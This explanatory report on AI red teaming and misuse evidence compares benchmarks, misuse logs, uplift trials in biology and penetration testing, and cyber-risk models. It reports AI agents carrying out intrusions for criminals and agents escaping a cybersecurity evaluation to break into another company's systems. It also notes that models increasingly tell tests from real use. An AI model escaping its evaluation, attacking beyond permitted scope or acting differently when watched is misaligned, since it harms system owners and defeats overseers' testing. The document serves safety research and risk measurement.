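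*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about teams that test ordinary computer security. None of the AI papers reported scanning a network or exploiting conventional software, and none of the security papers reported exploiting an AI component. Sinha and colleagues argue that real attackers go for whichever part is weakest. Their argument is about attacks on AI systems, but it also applies to attacks that use AI as a tool. The attacker in Mexico combined two companies' models with custom software, and a test of either model alone would have missed how they worked together.

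### Catastrophic goals and everyday misuse

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red teams tend to pick risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy. HarmBench includes chemical and biological harm among its categories. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

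Most recorded misuse is more ordinary.

| Kind of misuse | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images and role-play, including of children | Breached databases, Permiso's decoy, NCMEC's reports | Strong that it happens on a large scale; weak on the number of people |
| Fraud | OpenAI's case studies, Marchal and colleagues | Strong that it happens; weak on victims and losses |
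| Ordinary computer intrusion | Cisco Talos, OALABS Research, Anthropic's banned accounts | Strong on methods; weak on how common it is |
| Biological weapons | No case in the session-log studies | Very weak evidence that nobody is trying |

These sources can't be combined to estimate each kind's share of misuse, because most of them were limited in scope to one or two kinds. Sexual abuse, fraud and intrusion probably account for most of the misuse that researchers have documented, but it is less certain that they account for most of the misuse that happens.

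The last row needs particular care because researchers found the files on machines used for hacking, which are unlikely to hold evidence of someone planning a biological attack. Talos sorted its files into three kinds of activity: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and hunting for security flaws. If researchers had almost no chance of noticing a biological case, the rule of three sets no useful limit on how often such cases occur.

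### What agents changed

Until 2025, the published evidence on hacking mostly showed people using AI as an assistant. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) gives examples from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. People looked up known software flaws, asked for help with scripts and researched the staff of organisations they wanted to attack. A red team that spent its time on autonomous, many-step attacks could have seemed to be testing for something few attackers were doing.

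The logs of 2025 and 2026, especially those from the Mexican case and Hephaestus, showed that those red teams had been right to prepare for agents that can carry out much of an intrusion. The evidence for this ability is strong because it comes from several independent collections that include the commands and their results. None of these collections shows what share of all intrusions agents now carry out.

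Because of agents, testers can also no longer judge how sophisticated an attack will be from how sophisticated the request is. The intruder in the OALABS case left complex work to Claude with instructions as short as two words. This weakens a conclusion that readers might draw from Apruzzese and colleagues' work, that simple tactics mean a technically simple attack, which was usually true in 2022.

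The Turkish speaker whose cryptocurrency mining earned money did not need this help. They got into other people's machines by trying blank, default and weak passwords, and reached 814 installations of one file-sharing program, most of which still used the default password.

The logs partly support another common assumption, that AI gives novices the abilities of experts. Amazon's evaluation assumes that models can lower the barrier to cyberattacks by turning expert knowledge into plain instructions. The OALABS attacker seems to have been a novice and still succeeded often. However, Talos found that skilled people gained more from AI, and Anthropic found only a weak link between skill and risk.

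The sources disagree partly because they measured different things. OALABS counted break-ins, Talos judged the quality of what people built, and Anthropic scored how worrying each account was. There is good evidence that novices gain something from AI, but not that it makes them equal to experts.

### The case for testing ahead of the evidence

The best defence of red teaming is that logs can't contain harms that haven't happened yet. Suppose one kind of fraud costs $100 million a year, while a deliberately caused epidemic has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $1 trillion. The epidemic's expected cost is $1 billion a year, ten times the fraud's. Yet there is a 99% chance of no such epidemic in ten years, so a record of every harm in that time would probably contain plenty of fraud and no epidemic. Records might reveal someone's preparations for an epidemic, but only if that person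 used a service whose logs someone examined.

Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A red team can reduce the uncertainty by showing that a form of misuse is possible before a criminal does it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Talos took this as evidence that the capability for such attacks already existed and that criminals would soon use it. The episode also shows that testing can cause harm.

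The rarer a harm is, the more prompts a test needs to detect it. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. If the rate is one in 100,000, the test needs nearly 300,000. A clean result on an ordinary benchmark can therefore be good evidence about common harms but provides very little about rare ones, even if the prompts are realistic.

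Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If a dangerous model answered one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and an acceptable model one in 2,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the campaign's failure. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by only a third. So even when a method usually succeeds against dangerous models, testers need to know how often it succeeds against acceptable ones.

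*Comparison requires valid measurement* proposes defining what a red team measures in relation to a threat model that includes probabilities. Testers could use logs to estimate some of these probabilities, such as how often attackers return after a refusal, if they corrected for the careful attackers missing from the logs.

This defence justifies looking for catastrophic goals that no log contains, but not testing hacking with single questions when records of long sessions exist. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Logs of real misuse largely avoid this problem, although they only cover models already in use.

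### Measuring uplift

A log can show only what someone achieved with AI, so it can't measure uplift, which also depends on what the same person would have achieved without it. Without Claude, the OALABS attacker might have broken into no companies, or might have bought a ready-made tool and broken into ten. A compliance test, which checks whether a model agrees to a harmful request, can't measure uplift either, because it doesn't involve an attacker.

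Researchers can estimate how much AI affects people's results by randomly assigning them to work with or without it and comparing the two groups. Random assignment means that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

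Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The results were compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think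 it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

This trial shows why a harmful reply is a poor measure of uplift. The models gave participants step-by-step instructions for some tasks, which a compliance test could count as a serious safeguard failure. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for another task, and participants still had to do the laboratory work by hand.

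Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where they did all the work on a computer. Their accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The reported improvement of 4.16 times appears to compare odds. On one long-form virology test, the group without AI did about as well as the group with it.

Hacking takes place on computers, where an agent can carry out the steps itself, so the laboratory result may be a poor guide to cyberattacks. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people and paired those with similar experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Each person had eight hours to attack their own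 copy of the same network.

People with AI made more valid findings and reached more of the network's machines than people without it, and more of them got results on its internal machines. They also attacked many more systems outside the permitted area. But the person with the highest score worked without AI, so access to AI did not make up for every difference in skill.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent by itself with the same model and time limit, and it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. One run is weak evidence about what agents can do alone, especially since attackers have used other systems to complete intrusions automatically. Still, the result suggests that testing an agent alone can underestimate what a person and an agent can do together.

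Controlled comparisons have their own weaknesses. Volunteers don't risk prison and may not try as hard as criminals who need money. The models also date quickly, and those in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, so its results shouldn't reassure anyone about current models. And a trial measures how well people do after they agree to take part, so it can't show whether AI leads more people to attempt a crime.

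### Tests and risk models built from real misuse

Some researchers have tried to design tests around observed misuse. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the 12,000 attempts, along with records of past cyberattacks, to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware. They then looked for the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise from attackers, since AI could make the biggest difference there, and chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested the skills needed at those stages.

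Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and 30% at developing malware, but only about 6% at exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. That result is now mainly of historical interest because Google reported a fully automated attack in 2026.

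An earlier paper found that existing evaluations paid too little attention to how attackers hide and keep their access. Anthropic's later study supports this, since nearly 65% of the banned accounts it covered had used AI to disguise files or code.

A test based on real misuse still relies on some assumptions. One major source for Rodriguez and colleagues was the use of Gemini by known state-linked hacking groups, whose goals may differ from those of ordinary criminals. The researchers also favoured attacks that seemed likely to benefit from AI, and they allowed the model only 30 commands per challenge, whereas Claude Code ran an average of 156 per session in the Mexican case.

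Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and tried to estimate damage. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each based on four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by only 20%, the expected damage rises to about $104 million. A trial like Yu and colleagues' can help estimate the chance of success, but it would not measure growth in the number of attackers and attempts.

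Murray and colleagues based their figures for the situation without AI on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then asked how AI would change each factor, given its scores on two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts made these estimates for one kind of attack, and language models simulating experts helped extend the method to the others.

In the models, the AI of the time increased risk in seven of the nine cases. The modelled uplift was not consistently larger for either unskilled or skilled attackers, which fits the mixed evidence from the logs. But the estimates of its size still come from judgement, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

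The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no such limit. AI companies could help measure these quantities by counting how many accounts tried a particular kind of attack and how often they came back.
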